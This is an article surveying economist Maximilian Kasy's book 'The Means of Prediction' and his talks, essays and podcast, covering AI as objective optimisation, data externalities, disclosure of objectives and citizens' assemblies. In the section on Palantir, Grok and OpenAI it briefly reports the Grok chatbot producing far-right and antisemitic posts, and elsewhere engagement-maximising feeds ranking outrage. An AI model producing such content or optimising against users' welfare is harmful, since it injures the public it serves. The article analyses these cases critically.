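# Maximilian Kasy's interviews, essays and talks on "The Means of Prediction"

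## Kasy, the book and his public appearances

Maximilian Kasy is a professor of economics at the University of Oxford who works on machine learning, economic inequality and the design of experiments. In October 2025 the University of Chicago Press published his first book for general readers, *The Means of Prediction: How AI Really Works (and Who Benefits)*. In it he explains how artificial intelligence (AI) works and argues that the people AI systems affect should have a say in what those systems optimise. He has made the same case in lectures, interviews, a newspaper essay, a podcast and a policy brief, mostly to audiences outside computer science.

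### Background

Kasy came to AI through statistics. He took degrees in mathematics and economics at the University of Vienna, then a master's in statistics and a doctorate in economics at Berkeley, and he taught at UCLA and Harvard before Oxford. For years his main subject was econometrics, the statistical methods economists use to study subjects such as wages and public finance. In *Not Inevitable*, an Economics for Inclusive Prosperity podcast episode about the book, he said he had moved slowly into machine learning theory over fifteen years. *Presentations*, the list of talks on his website, fits that account. In 2013 he was lecturing on why experimenters should not randomise, and by May 2020 he was speaking on fairness, equality and power in algorithmic decisions.

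At Oxford, Kasy coordinates a group on machine learning and economics and teaches machine learning theory to graduate students. His course *Foundations of Machine Learning* runs from decision theory through neural networks and language models to fairness and differential privacy (a mathematical guarantee that the output of a data analysis barely depends on whether any one person's record was included). He gives students the introduction to *The Means of Prediction* alongside the lecture slides.

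In a separate line of research, Kasy uses field experiments to study what policy can do about inequality. He has studied pilots of a job guarantee, which promises paid work to people who cannot find it, and of a basic income, a regular cash payment without conditions. He evaluated a job guarantee in Marienthal, an Austrian village that social scientists know from a 1930s study of mass unemployment. In October 2025, as the book came out, he lectured at the London School of Economics (LSE) on two field experiments, one for each policy.

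### The argument and its terms

In *The Means of Prediction*, Kasy (2025) defines AI as the building of systems that make decisions automatically to maximize some "measurable reward". Such a system takes in data and puts out an action. Someone chooses in advance which number the action should maximize, and this number is called the objective, or reward. On a social media site, it might be the number of clicks on advertisements. The definition follows the standard textbooks. It is narrower than the usage in which AI means anything to do with data, and broader than the one in which it means only large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

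Chatbots still fit the definition. In *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI*, Kasy (2026) describes their training objective as a weighted combination of success at predicting the next word and high ratings from human annotators. But the definition also covers programs that screen job applicants, manage gig workers or choose bombing targets. These programs make predictions about individual people, and Kasy thinks such predictions have had the more serious social consequences so far. Much of his argument is already in the definition, because if an AI system always maximises a stated objective, somebody must have stated it, and one can ask who that was.

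Machine learning uses data and statistical methods to build such systems. It displaced the expert systems of the 1980s, for which programmers wrote down human knowledge by hand. In its most common form, supervised learning, a program predicts an outcome from known features. It might predict a person's identity from a photograph or a candidate's future performance from a CV. The program overfits when it treats accidents in past data as patterns, which Kasy compares to superstition, and underfits when it is too simple to pick up real patterns. To find a balance, engineers use cross-validation, which tests predictions on data held back from training.

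"The means of prediction" is Kasy's term for the resources that AI requires, which are data, computing power, expertise and energy. The phrase plays on Karl Marx's "means of production", the industrial assets whose owners held power over everyone else.

Kasy argues in the book that the conflicts that matter in AI are between people. Different people want different things, so a system that maximises one objective has winners and losers even when it works perfectly. The owners of the means of prediction choose the objective, and under capitalism they generally choose profit. Films, technology executives and some academics tell a story of humans against machines, in which AI either destroys humanity or makes its labour worthless. Kasy thinks this story hides the conflicts between people and makes AI seem inevitable. (In later appearances he opposes both "doomers" and "boomers", the latter being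 people who expect AI to solve humanity's problems.) Computer scientists tend to look for an optimisation error, a failure of the system to achieve the objective it was given. Kasy replies that a hiring algorithm that rejects people with children or elderly parents to look after may be maximising profit very well, and that the problem is the objective. He proposes democratic control, meaning that the people affected by the decisions have a real say over the objective, whether in a workplace, a country or the world. Since people can only deliberate about what they understand, he also insists that anyone can grasp the basic ideas of AI.

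Kasy divides the book into five parts and twenty chapters. He opens with the story of humans against machines and his objections to it. Part II is a technical primer on supervised learning, deep learning and the trade-off between trying new actions and repeating those that have worked. In Part III, "Machine Power", he asks what makes a society good, who controls the means of prediction and who has enough leverage to change the objectives; his candidates include unions, consumer advocates, journalists and judges. Part IV applies the argument to value alignment, privacy, automation, fairness and explainability, with a chapter on each. Part V ends with possible democratic arrangements, among them sortition (choosing decision-makers by lot) and liquid democracy (letting voters vote directly or lend their vote to someone they trust). He says he has no detailed blueprint for the institutions.

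### From the 2022 slides to the book

Kasy used the phrase "democratic control of the means of prediction" three years before the book came out and about a month before ChatGPT was released. It was the title of his remarks on 26 October 2022, when he was discussant for the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu at an Oxford colloquium on ethics in AI. Kasy (2022) agreed with Acemoglu that technical progress creates winners and losers, that social decisions determine its direction, and that good decisions require democratic control. He disagreed, in a friendly way, about what sort of thing AI is.

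Acemoglu's work treats AI as a production technology. Total output F depends on capital, technology and the number of workers Lⱼ of each type j. If workers earn their marginal product, the extra output from hiring one more of them, then the wage is wⱼ = ∂F/∂Lⱼ. A new technology can raise F while lowering ∂F/∂Lⱼ. For example, an automated warehouse may ship far more parcels but gain less than before from one more packer, so packers' pay falls. Kasy accepted this reasoning, which also appears in the book, but he thought it left out what is peculiar to AI, that it makes decisions by optimising a reward. He therefore asked who chooses the reward, who controls the data, and who controls the hardware and software.

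At that stage the "means of prediction" covered all three, including the choice of reward. Four months later, in *The political economy of AI*, a public lecture at Oxford on 20 February 2023, Kasy (2023) separated the objective from "the means to obtain" it, which he listed as data and computational infrastructure. The book adds expertise and energy to these means and claims that whoever controls them gets to choose the objective. This causal claim is stronger than the 2022 thesis and needs its own evidence, because a government can in principle dictate an objective to a company whose computers it does not own. Kasy allows for this in the book, where he counts regulation and litigation as forms of leverage over the owners.

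In the 2023 lecture, Kasy also formally connected optimisation to politics by writing down the objective for several kinds of AI. A system that decides whom to treat, hire or lend to maximises E[h(X)·Y], the average of an outcome Y over the people selected, where h(X) is a rule that selects or rejects a person based on features X. The optimal rule selects anyone whose predicted outcome is positive. The mathematics does not determine what Y is. An employer can set it to a worker's contribution to profit, and a public agency using the same method could set it to the benefit for the person selected.

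To judge such a system from the standpoint of society, Kasy then introduced a welfare function F(v₁, …, vₙ), unrelated to the production function above, in which vᵢ is the welfare of person i. The weight ωᵢ = ∂F/∂vᵢ measures how much an improvement in that person's life counts. A society has to decide whether a gain for a homeless person counts for more than an equal gain for a millionaire. Kasy said there is no "objective" way to pick the weights, so better engineering cannot supply them. This alone does not show that a democratic body must choose them, since a philosopher or a benevolent official could also propose weights. Kasy's case for democratic control also relies on a separate premise about power. He argued that corporations mainly maximise profit, so the people affected need effective control if the objective is to reflect their welfare.

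He then went through five debates, setting a "standard view" beside his own. On value alignment, for example, the standard view is that a machine's objective may differ from human objectives, while his view is that the objectives of those who control the algorithm differ from everyone else's. Part IV of the book covers the same five topics in a different order. One of his remedies in 2023 was to refrain from deploying AI in some consequential settings.

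The lecture drew on a working paper, *The Political Economy of AI* (Kasy 2023), which he issued that year in two Oxford series and on the preprint server SocArXiv. He presented versions of the material at MIT in April 2023 and on 1 June in a seminar listed on Oxford's OxTalks under the paper's full title. The paper's subtitle, "Towards Democratic Control of the Means of Prediction", is nearly identical to the title of the book's last chapter. So Kasy developed the framework around advertising, hiring, credit and bail before chatbots dominated public discussion of AI, and his examples still reflect that.

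### Talks, September 2025 to December 2026

The book talks began shortly before publication. Knight Science Journalism's *Seminar* (2025), at MIT on 23 September, was for science journalists, and Kasy also scheduled talks that month at Harvard's Kennedy School of Government and at Yale Law School. Only listings of these three talks remain, but a short set of slides from that autumn preserves part of his standard talk. In the slides, titled *The Means of Prediction*, Kasy (2025) first asks the audience whether they are scared of AI, then goes through *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and *Ex Machina* before offering "a more accurate story".

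In October 2025, Kasy listed six dates for November: the venue Reference.point, the Oxford group of EAAMO (a network of researchers on algorithms and social inequality), Utrecht, the Barbican arts centre in London, LSE and Imperial College London. These are advance listings, although Kasy (2026) announced the LSE talk again on the social network Mastodon on 19 November, the day before it was due.

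He was in California the following month. Berkeley's Social Science Matrix, a research centre, recorded his talk on 2 December and released it on its Matrix Podcast. The next evening he appeared at Stanford University for *Max Kasy in conversation with Rob Reich on How AI Really Works* (2025). Reich is a political theorist who has written on democracy and digital technology, so he was well placed to question Kasy about institutions, but only an announcement of the event remains. Kasy had another event with economists at UC Davis on 5 December.

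In 2026 he spoke mostly to academic audiences in Europe. OxTalks (2026) lists a seminar on complexity economics on 4 February. Oxford Martin School's *Book talk* (2026) followed on 5 March, open to the public and online. The school's website has a recording but no transcript. INET Oxford, the economics institute where Kasy is a research fellow, had announced Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist who works on automation, as host. WU Vienna's *The Means of Prediction* announced a seminar on the economics of inequality on 14 April, and CREST's *Maximilian Kasy's Conference* (2026) took place in Paris on 5 May, with the sociologist Étienne Ollion as discussant. At the end of May, Bell Labs, the industrial research laboratory, advertised an online talk in its series on responsible AI. A subscriber to an Italian mailing list that received the notice noted the echo of Marx and jokingly asked whether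 somebody wanted to restart the class struggle (Nexa, *The Means of Prediction*).

Suhrkamp also published a German edition, *Die Mittel der Prädiktion*, in 2026. In *Oxford-Ökonom*, a review in the economics magazine *Surplus* on 17 August, Hauser (2026) admired the book's methodical clarity but found that it fell short as a critique of power. Kasy's latest engagement was Berlin Review's *Whose Apocalypse?* (2026), a panel on 1 December at the Volksbühne, a large Berlin theatre, with the political writer Asma Mhalla and Jakob Uszkoreit, one of the inventors of the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models. Publicity for his earlier talks had stressed public resignation about AI. The Berlin organisers began theirs with news that AI had solved some of the hardest problems in mathematics and with estimates of a 10 to 15 per cent chance of human extinction, so they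 were inviting Kasy to defend his view against much that had happened since he wrote the book.

### Interviews, essays and the podcast

The written appearances are fewer, and they present more of the argument. Kasy lists three interviews in *Reviews and media coverage*. Stone Center (2025), a research centre on inequality at the City University of New York, published its interview as text on 4 November 2025 under the heading "Who's Afraid of AI?" The other two are in German. The Austrian outlet Moment asked how AI could benefit the many, and the economist Alexander Spermann used Kasy's claim that the struggle is not between humans and machines as his headline.

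Kasy's essay for the *New York Times*, also from November 2025, was titled "How A.I. Can Use Your Personal Data to Hurt Your Neighbor", which summarizes his case against leaving privacy to individual choice. The website Literary Hub ran an extract from the book and wrote in the headline that Big Tech's abuse of AI "doesn't need to be inevitable".

The two fullest texts come from Economics for Inclusive Prosperity, a network of economists who want their discipline to serve broader goals than growth. One is the podcast, an undated conversation with the host Ralph Ranalli, which the network published with a transcript. Ranalli asked about matters that Kasy's slides cover only briefly, such as whether people change their behaviour once an algorithm starts making predictions about them. Kasy said they do, and gave the example of borrowers who try to game their credit scores. The other is the research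 brief on the "production function of AI", dated January 2026, though Kasy was still checking figures for it on 10 February. In it he restates the book's thesis for readers interested in policy and adds a more technical account of how data and computing power turn into performance, which he uses to forecast the limits of AI.

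## How he explains the argument, and what he says about AI companies

Kasy usually presents the same argument to general audiences in the same order. He starts with films about murderous machines and responds that AI is really optimisation. He argues that somebody has to pick the objective and that whoever controls the inputs gets to pick it, so the people affected should have a say. In his autumn 2025 slides, he fits everything after the films onto one page. He used the same order when he presented the book at Harvard's Kennedy School, judging by Mert Geyiktepe's summary on the school's website.

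### From the films to the objective

Kasy takes the fears behind the films seriously. People are afraid of losing their livelihoods, their autonomy and those they love, and *The Terminator* plays on these fears. But he thinks such stories don't show what people could decide differently.

In an interview and in the policy brief, Kasy compares the doomers, who expect AI to eliminate humanity, with the boomers, who expect it to cure cancer and stop climate change. He cites the journalist Karen Hao for the two labels. He argues that both camps assume that AI is inevitable, that intelligence lies on a single scale, and that a machine that passes the human level will keep improving itself. He denies that AI could take over at all, but his political argument depends only on the weaker claim that people are making the choices.

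Kasy told the Stone Center (2025) that the book opens with these two camps. But in the uncorrected proofs of the introduction, he uses neither label and pairs the extinction story with the one about obsolete workers. He cites a 2023 Goldman Sachs report claiming that generative AI might replace 300 million full-time workers in Europe and the United States. He may have revised the opening before printing, or he may have been describing it in words he picked up later. The newer pairing lets him criticise both those who sell AI as salvation and those who warn against it.

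He next argues that AI is optimisation. He spends six chapters of the book on how AI works, and in interviews he reduces them to this one idea. On the Economics for Inclusive Prosperity podcast he said that to discuss a system usefully, the public needs to know its objective, the actions open to it and the data it uses. To argue about Facebook, for example, people need to know that its algorithm maximises clicks on advertisements and keeps them on the site to get those clicks, but they can ignore the latest neural network design. This is good teaching, but it leaves out overfitting and underfitting, which the book uses to explain how a system can fail at its own objective.

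Kasy used the example of university admissions at the Kennedy School to show that somebody has to choose the algorithm's objective. An algorithm could admit the students with the highest expected test scores, promote social mobility, or try to make up for past injustice. People disagree about which a university should do, and no improvement to the algorithm will settle that disagreement.

Kasy says that, in practice, whoever controls the means of prediction makes the choice. He then argues for democratic control. On the podcast he based this on a right to self-government, which people cannot exercise individually when a system makes decisions for all of them. Juncheng Tao (2026), in *From Democratic Control to Generative Risk*, finds two defences of democracy in the book. One is that it would align AI more closely with social welfare, and the other is that people are entitled to a say in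 what affects them, whatever the results.

### Why the outrage feed is not an error

The social media feed is the clearest example of what Kasy means by a disputed objective. Suppose a platform wants to rank posts to get as many advertising clicks as possible. If its engineers settle on a ranking that gets fewer clicks than it could, they have made an optimisation error. But suppose they find the best ranking for clicks, and it puts angry posts at the top because angry people stay longer and see more advertisements. The system has then done its job. If social welfare falls, it is because the company wanted clicks and other people wanted welfare, and better engineering for clicks would make things worse.

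In the brief, Kasy mentions a more familiar kind of complaint, that a feed uses clickbait to get quick clicks when it should be building long-term engagement. The company also wants long-term engagement, so it has good reason to fix that problem, but it doesn't have the same reason to tone down outrage.

Kasy is careful in print about how much harm the feeds do. In a passage of the book quoted in a review by Spring Magazine, a left-wing Canadian outlet, he writes that the decisions that make Mark Zuckerberg rich "might" also undermine the democratic process or harm teenagers' mental health. *Humanity Needs Democratic Control of AI* (2025), a review in Jacobin, blames the algorithms for a surge in anxiety, lost sleep and distress about body image, without Kasy's hedge. His distinction doesn't depend on the stronger claim, but the case for doing something about the feeds would be weaker without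 that claim.

Tao's harder objection is that a neural network trained to maximise engagement may come to rely on hidden proxies and accidental correlations, so people can know exactly what a system is for and still not know what it will do. Kasy acknowledges that objectives can misfire. In his slides he compares a slightly wrong objective to teaching to the test, where a school raises its scores and neglects everything the test leaves out. But he calls democratic control "more important", and in the book he writes that when AI causes harm, imperfect optimisation is usually not the problem. This is a claim about frequency, and he supports it with examples he has chosen. It is plausible for feeds, hiring and insurance, but Tao doubts that a framework built on such cases applies to systems that write text and act on their own.

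### Palantir, Grok and OpenAI

Facebook is Kasy's standard example of a company that pursues profit. He also brings up Palantir, a data-analysis company, because it builds algorithms that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses to target raids. He told the Stone Center that if ICE had to disclose its objective, it might be the number of people deported, which he inferred from what the agency does.

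Kasy does not mention ICE in the proofs of the book's preface and introduction, where his examples of state power are predictive policing, detention before trial, the secret police of surveillance states and the bombing of Gaza. In the interviews he pairs it with Facebook, although the profit motive cannot explain a government agency's goals. ICE also answers to an elected government, so an official could say that voters have already chosen its objective. Kasy could reply that by democratic control he means a say for the people affected, and on the podcast he warned against handing AI to whoever runs the government at the moment. But deportation raids most affect migrants who cannot vote, and many citizens would refuse them a say over immigration enforcement. Anyone who applies his principle to ICE must first decide who counts as affected, and people may disagree about that as strongly as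 about the objective.

Kasy argues in the brief that an owner's values enter a chatbot most explicitly in the later stage of training, when developers use human ratings. His example is Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk controls, which began regularly producing far-right and antisemitic posts. Musk said Grok had been too compliant with its users' prompts, which amounts to calling the change an optimisation error. The MIT economist David Autor (2026), reviewing the book in the *Journal of Economic Literature*, does not accept this and sees a conflict between Grok's owners and the public. A botched update and a deliberate one could produce the same posts, so one would need the instructions and ratings used in training to tell them apart. Kasy's point about control stands whether or not the change was deliberate, because Musk's company chose how to train Grok and when to release it.

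Kasy uses OpenAI to illustrate what the inputs cost. By 10 February 2026 the company had raised $57.9 billion, according to a company database he cites, and had spent much of it on computing power. He sees this as a political problem as well as a business decision, because universities and other non-commercial groups can no longer compete, which leaves a few companies in control. He also told Stone Center that data centres need drinkable water for cooling, and that in some poorer countries, which he did not name, they have left communities without drinking water.

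### Scraped data, ethics courses and "leave it to us"

OpenAI had to pay for its computers, but AI companies took much of their training data from the internet without paying the people who wrote it. Kasy calls this "primitive accumulation", Marx's term for acquiring capital by means outside the market. The usual example is enclosure, in which English landowners turned common land into private property. Kasy counts Wikipedia, academic papers and newspapers such as the *New York Times* as part of the modern commons. On the Economics for Inclusive Prosperity podcast he said that companies scrape the internet and then resell it to us. He also said that an asset gives its owner both an income and a right of control, and that the book is mostly about control.

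Autor grants that nobody has fenced off the web pages, which are still online, but he calls this practically meaningless if machines trained on them displace the illustrators, translators and reporters who made them. The analogy with enclosure therefore fits income better than access, because a translator may lose her customers but keeps her translations, while a villager who lost the common could no longer graze a cow there. Autor adds that enclosure benefited farming, but that it had harmful effects on who got the gains and involved almost no democratic process. So somebody can accept the comparison and still expect AI to make society richer overall.

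Kasy does not object to the popular remedy of teaching engineers ethics, but he thinks it cannot do much in a company that has to sell advertisements. Facebook's revenue would still depend on ad sales even if its engineers cared about hate speech and teenage mental health. When the podcast's host suggested sending managers to ethics classes too, Kasy replied that managers supposedly have a duty to maximise profits. His argument is persuasive about individual engineers but less so about those who act together, and Kasy himself lists tech workers among the people who could change AI.

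He is more critical of what companies tell policymakers, which he summed up to Stone Center as "We're the smart guys. Just leave it to us." Kasy answers that the basic ideas are accessible and old. On the podcast he traced them back some 200 years, to astronomers who wanted to predict the paths of planets, and said the change since then is in the scale of the data and computing power. Autor agrees, noting that voters can decide who has the right of way at a crosswalk without being automotive engineers. His example holds for choosing the rule, but checking whether a car's brakes work still takes an engineer. If Tao is correct about hidden proxies, citizens who set an objective will also need experts they trust to check whether the system follows it.

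### Does control of the inputs decide the objective?

Kasy's argument rests mostly on the step from controlling AI's inputs to choosing its objective, which he states without qualification in the brief: "Who controls these inputs controls AI." His own examples are less clear-cut. Palantir supplies the expertise for ICE's system, but ICE is the customer and presumably decides what the system is for. In the proofs, Kasy says more loosely that people with social power determine the objectives of AI. This version covers the ICE case and is easier to defend, but it no longer explains where the power comes from.

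Consumers might also discipline companies, as they do in other markets. Autor raises this objection by saying that nobody needs a political economy of breakfast cereals, because people who dislike a cereal don't buy it. He thinks the enclosure argument answers this, since taking everyone's data is more than a normal market transaction, but he also remarks that Kasy does not fully say whether his case is about AI or about corporate power in general. A more direct answer for social media is that users aren't the paying customers and can't easily leave, because their friends are on the platform. Kasy argues that companies make leaving difficult on purpose. Phone customers can call people on any network, and nothing technical prevents social media sites from connecting in the same way, but the platforms block this and then collect more data from the users who stay.

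Skilled staff are a partial exception to the owners' control. Expertise is one of Kasy's four inputs, and the people who have it can resign. Tao notes that the book credits technical workers with bargaining power because building a good model takes practical experience as well as formal knowledge.

Downloadable models weaken the link further. Some developers publish their models' trained parameters, and anyone with modest computing power can continue training such a model for their own purposes. If Kasy is right that values enter most explicitly in this later training, a hospital or a trade union could supply its own values without raising billions of dollars, though it would still depend on a large developer to release the model.

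Kasy argues in the book, in a passage that Autor quotes, that as long as companies choose objectives for profit, anyone who wants to change those objectives needs leverage over profits. Suppose a platform earns £100 million a year from an angry feed and would earn £90 million from a calmer one. If keeping the angry feed leads to a fine, a boycott or a strike that costs the platform more than £10 million a year, the calmer feed becomes more profitable. The owners still control every input and want profit, but they now give the algorithm a different objective. Owners of the inputs therefore choose the objective within limits that customers, staff, competitors and governments can change. This claim is more modest and more believable than the one in the brief.

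### The stories he opposes and the people he addresses

If so many people have leverage, one might ask why they don't use it. Kasy's explanation is what he calls ideological obfuscation. Ideology, as he defines it in the slides, presents one group's interests as everybody's, choices as necessities, and social relationships as technical ones. He lists four popular stories about AI that do this:

- Man versus machine, which hides the conflicts within society.
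- The intelligence explosion, which turns a series of human choices into a process that runs by itself.
- Only experts understand AI, which keeps the public from controlling tech companies.
- If we don't do it, China will, which makes the race look politically inevitable.

A story can suit the companies and still be true, so each of the four needs an answer on its merits. Dani Rodrik, the economist who joined Kasy at the Kennedy School, asked him about China. According to Geyiktepe, Kasy replied that distributing control of AI within the United States would not endanger the country's position in the global competition for power. A school board that chooses the purpose of its own software seems unlikely to endanger that position, but a public body with the power to stop a leading company's next model might. Kasy's reply does not distinguish between the two cases.

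Kasy wants to address "agents of change" rather than engineers and executives. These are people with an interest in changing AI, values that move them to act, and leverage over those who control the inputs. He names the click workers who label training data, the gig workers whom algorithms manage, and tech employees. He also includes journalists, who can cause scandals, and consumers, although he concedes that consumers have no union and mostly exert pressure by leaving after a scandal. Judges and legislators can use competition, privacy, intellectual property and anti-discrimination law, and on the podcast he particularly stressed technical standards, which could make it easier for users to switch platforms.

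This list is Kasy's best answer to the objection in *Surplus* that the book falls short as a critique of power. Hauser opens that review with Marx's speculation that machines built on society's general knowledge might one day free people from necessary labour, and observes that AI seems to be doing the opposite. Kasy could reply that he says who holds power, what it rests on and who could challenge it, which is more than many critics of AI do. That would answer a complaint that he ignores power, but critics could still say he underestimates it, because the agents of change he lists are much weaker than the companies. Listing them does not explain how they would win. The click workers he describes, for example, are poorly paid and have little security, in countries such as Kenya and Venezuela.

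He has one idea for strengthening them, though it comes from his other line of research. On the podcast he described a basic income as an unlimited strike fund paid for by taxes, since people who can afford to walk out can bargain harder. But a government would have to introduce it first, probably against the wishes of the employers who would face the strikes.

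## What he proposes: collective control of data, disclosure and citizens' assemblies

A strike fund helps people who can walk out on an employer, but an insurer's algorithm also makes decisions about people who don't work for the insurer. Kasy argues that letting each person choose who may have their data, the privacy protection most of them would think of, cannot protect them. This is the subject of his *New York Times* essay, and he explains the reasoning in a short commentary and in the policy brief.

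### How private data can hurt other people

In *Individual property rights or collective democratic governance?*, Kasy starts by distinguishing the interests of those who collect data from the interests of the people the data describe, the data subjects. A collector, such as a technology company or a census office, wants people to stop withholding information. Data subjects, as a group, want to make sure nobody uses the results against them.

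Differential privacy serves the collector. Let x and x′ be two datasets that are identical except that only one of them includes a particular person's record. Let M be a procedure, with some randomness in it, that turns a dataset into a published result. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair in either order and every set S of possible results,

P(M(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(x′) ∈ S).

If ε is 0.1, then e^ε is about 1.105, so including or leaving out one person's data can make any result at most about 10.5 per cent more likely. A common looser version adds a small number δ to the right-hand side.

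In the brief, Kasy gives the example of a health insurer that learns to predict a disease from publicly available facts about people. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a hospital has records on 10,000 former miners, 2,000 of whom have lung disease, and on 10,000 other people, 300 of whom have it. The hospital adds a random error to each count, positive or negative and ten in size on average, and publishes 2,007 and 291. (If the errors follow a Laplace distribution, ε is 0.1.) A miner can share his record safely, because it changes the count by at most one and the error hides that. But the insurer still learns that about 20 per cent of former miners have the disease, against 3 per cent of other people, and it can refuse to cover any former miner, including healthy ones and those who never gave the hospital any data. No miner could have prevented this by withholding his record, because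 that would at most have lowered the true count from 2,000 to 1,999.

In the commentary, Kasy argues that differential privacy can leave people worse off. Job applicants who expect to have children, or to look after elderly relatives, have good reason to hide it from employers. Suppose a differentially private survey removes the risk of answering honestly, so they do. The employer can then use the survey to estimate how applicants' public features predict their private answers. If the predictions are good, the employer can work out roughly what each applicant answered, and what people who never took the survey would have answered. Even if the predictions are weak, the employer could use them to reject many people. Without the privacy guarantee, applicants would have kept quiet and the employer would not have learned how to make these predictions.

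Economists call this effect on other people a data externality, and Kasy compares it with climate change. On the Economics for Inclusive Prosperity podcast he said that his own flights hardly affect his risk of a climate disaster, but that everybody's flights together affect it a great deal. In the commentary he likens differential privacy to subsidising carbon emissions to compensate people for global warming. The problem arises only when a system learns from data. A benefits office that applies a fixed income limit to each applicant's payslip creates none, because one person's payslip has no bearing on another person's claim.

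Kasy reads the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, as a set of individual property rights that let people withhold their data, have them deleted, or trade them for services. He concludes that such rights cannot prevent the harm to the miners or the parents, and adds that many people have little choice about joining a platform that all their friends use. He doesn't want to abolish these rights, and on the podcast he agreed that people should be able to know what data others hold about them. Privacy rights can also keep a diagnosis from an employer, and they limit what an official can see when deciding from a person's own file.

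Kasy argues convincingly against relying on individual consent, but he goes further and calls democratic control by data subjects the only way to make AI serve everyone. A parliament could forbid insurers to use people's former occupations, which would protect the miners without any new institution. Such a law is also a collective decision, so it fits his reasoning about externalities, which does not favour one form of collective control over another. A blanket ban on collecting the data would be a mistake by his own standards, because doctors could use the same pattern to screen former miners early. People have to decide what others may do with a prediction, and in the brief Kasy says this takes negotiation because some gain and others lose.

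### Disclosing the objective

Kasy told the Stone Center that the law should probably combine disclosure with co-determination. Anyone who runs an automated decision system would first have to disclose its objective, which he thinks would be fairly easy to implement. Co-determination, a formal share in the decision for the people affected, would come next, and he expects it to be harder. On the podcast he compared the disclosure requirement to financial reporting, since companies already have to publish accounts that meet certain standards. He thought the requirement could win broad political support.

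The podcast's host objected that even developers don't fully understand some of their systems. Kasy replied by distinguishing three things people might want explained. Engineers want to know how a neural network turns its inputs into outputs, which remains an open research problem. A rejected job applicant wants to know why she was rejected, and perhaps what she could change before applying again. Citizens deciding whether and how to regulate a system need to know only its objective, actions and data, as in his Facebook example. Kasy considers this last kind of explanation the most important for democratic control and by far the easiest to provide.

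Financial accounts are useful because accountants agree on what counts as revenue, auditors check the figures, and false statements carry penalties. Kasy does not describe anything equivalent for objectives, and without it a company could publish something true but uninformative. For example, an employer's program might reject future parents because it maximises predicted hours worked, even if the employer never told it to reject them. The employer could disclose that objective as "job performance". Outsiders would need the exact variable and some figures on who gets rejected to notice the conflict. In his slides on discrimination, Kasy does propose measuring how algorithms affect inequality between and within groups, which would help here but requires evidence about results as well as a statement of the objective.

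Language models are a harder case for disclosure. Developers train them to predict the next word, to earn high ratings from annotators, and to solve mathematics and coding problems with known solutions. A developer could publish the full formula, including the weight on each goal, and the public would still not know how the chatbot responds to a question about abortion or to a suicidal teenager, because that depends heavily on what the developer told the annotators to prefer.

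OpenAI already publishes something closer to what the public would want to know in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, which it revised on 29 October 2026. In the announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explains that models need to exercise judgement where their instructions run out, so it organised the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec, sets the boundaries and trains the models to respect them, while developers direct their applications within those boundaries and users direct the model's work subject to both. Kasy asks who picks the objective, and under the Spec it is OpenAI.

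But a company can publish a description of intended behaviour without disclosing its training objective, including how much weight it gives to each kind of reward and whether it also rewards answers that keep people using the product. The models also may not behave as described. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, OpenAI acknowledged that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version and said that it was exploring new training methods. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found them similar in philosophy and practice. People would most need to argue about the difficult cases, but he complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers, which leaves readers unsure what OpenAI wants in difficult ones.

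Kasy's rule of naming the number that a system maximises works much better for Facebook's feed than for chatbots, so a disclosure law for chatbots would have to cover the intended behaviour, the rewards used in training and tests of what the model does.

### Citizens' assemblies and the Irish example

Once people know the objective, Kasy wants some of them to be able to change it. For this he most often mentions the citizens' assembly, which he usually calls a citizens' council. In the brief he compares it to jury duty. A randomly selected, representative group would meet regularly, gather information and make decisions. In the privacy commentary he adds that members should receive appropriate pay, time and access to experts, and that their decisions about an algorithm's actions and objectives should be binding. He also likes liquid democracy, in which people can delegate their votes, and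 would let delegates pass those votes on to others.

His modern precedent is Ireland. He told the Stone Center that the Irish brought together 100 randomly selected people to discuss marriage equality, abortion and birth control, "very controversial topics in a highly Catholic country". They met people from all sides for a year and recommended liberalising measures on every issue. These details come from Kasy's loose spoken summary of several debates. If they are broadly right, they support his claim that ordinary people can deal with hard questions that initially divide them.

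It is weaker support for giving such a group power over a company, because the assembly in his account only made recommendations. Kasy told the Stone Center that decisions about AI would "possibly" be binding, but in the commentary he leaves out "possibly". A company could ignore an advisory assembly's recommendations. In the book, Kasy criticises the "mere consulting role" that people often have in participatory design, where developers invite users to comment on a product. An assembly with binding power would need a law to establish that power and somebody to enforce its decisions. When the Stone Center asked whether a democratically controlled agency should enforce rules on the owners of AI, he described a process of several stages without endorsing or rejecting the idea.

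The other difficulty is whom to select from. Ireland could draw its members from the country's population. For an algorithm, Kasy proposes in his commentary a group that represents all the data subjects. But his argument about externalities shows that an algorithm can harm people who never supplied any data, such as the miners whose records were not at the hospital. The brief's term "stakeholders" is better because it covers everyone affected, but someone has to decide who they are before the selection can start. That decision could largely determine the outcome, since an assembly of the insurer's present customers might vote to exclude the miners and keep their own premiums down.

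Kasy disclaims any blueprint in the book, but in interviews he is more definite about the order: people with leverage put pressure on the owners now, disclosure laws come next, and co-determination follows. This order makes the proposal easier to act on, since somebody could draft a disclosure bill without knowing how to run an assembly. He still hasn't said who would convene the assemblies, how they would settle conflicts with one another, or what would happen if a company ignored them.

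### Why not nationalise the companies?

Because of the book's title, the podcast's host asked whether Kasy wanted public ownership. Kasy said state control was not necessarily the goal, and suspected that even Marx and Engels might agree. In his view, democratic control does not require nationalising X and OpenAI today. A school board could decide on the algorithm its teachers use, and residents could tell their police department whether to use predictions to plan patrols. Users of a social media platform could have a say in how it selects what appears in their feeds, even though they live all over the world. Power would then shift gradually and in many places, and a bad government would not acquire all of it at once.

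He also thinks people would find it easier to agree. He told the Stone Center that a debate about whether Facebook should show more pro-Trump adverts would be hard, but he expects less partisan division over what a local school should achieve. He hopes that real control over such decisions would reduce polarisation and hostility to democratic institutions. This is plausible, but he gives no evidence for it, and school boards and police departments can be bitterly partisan.

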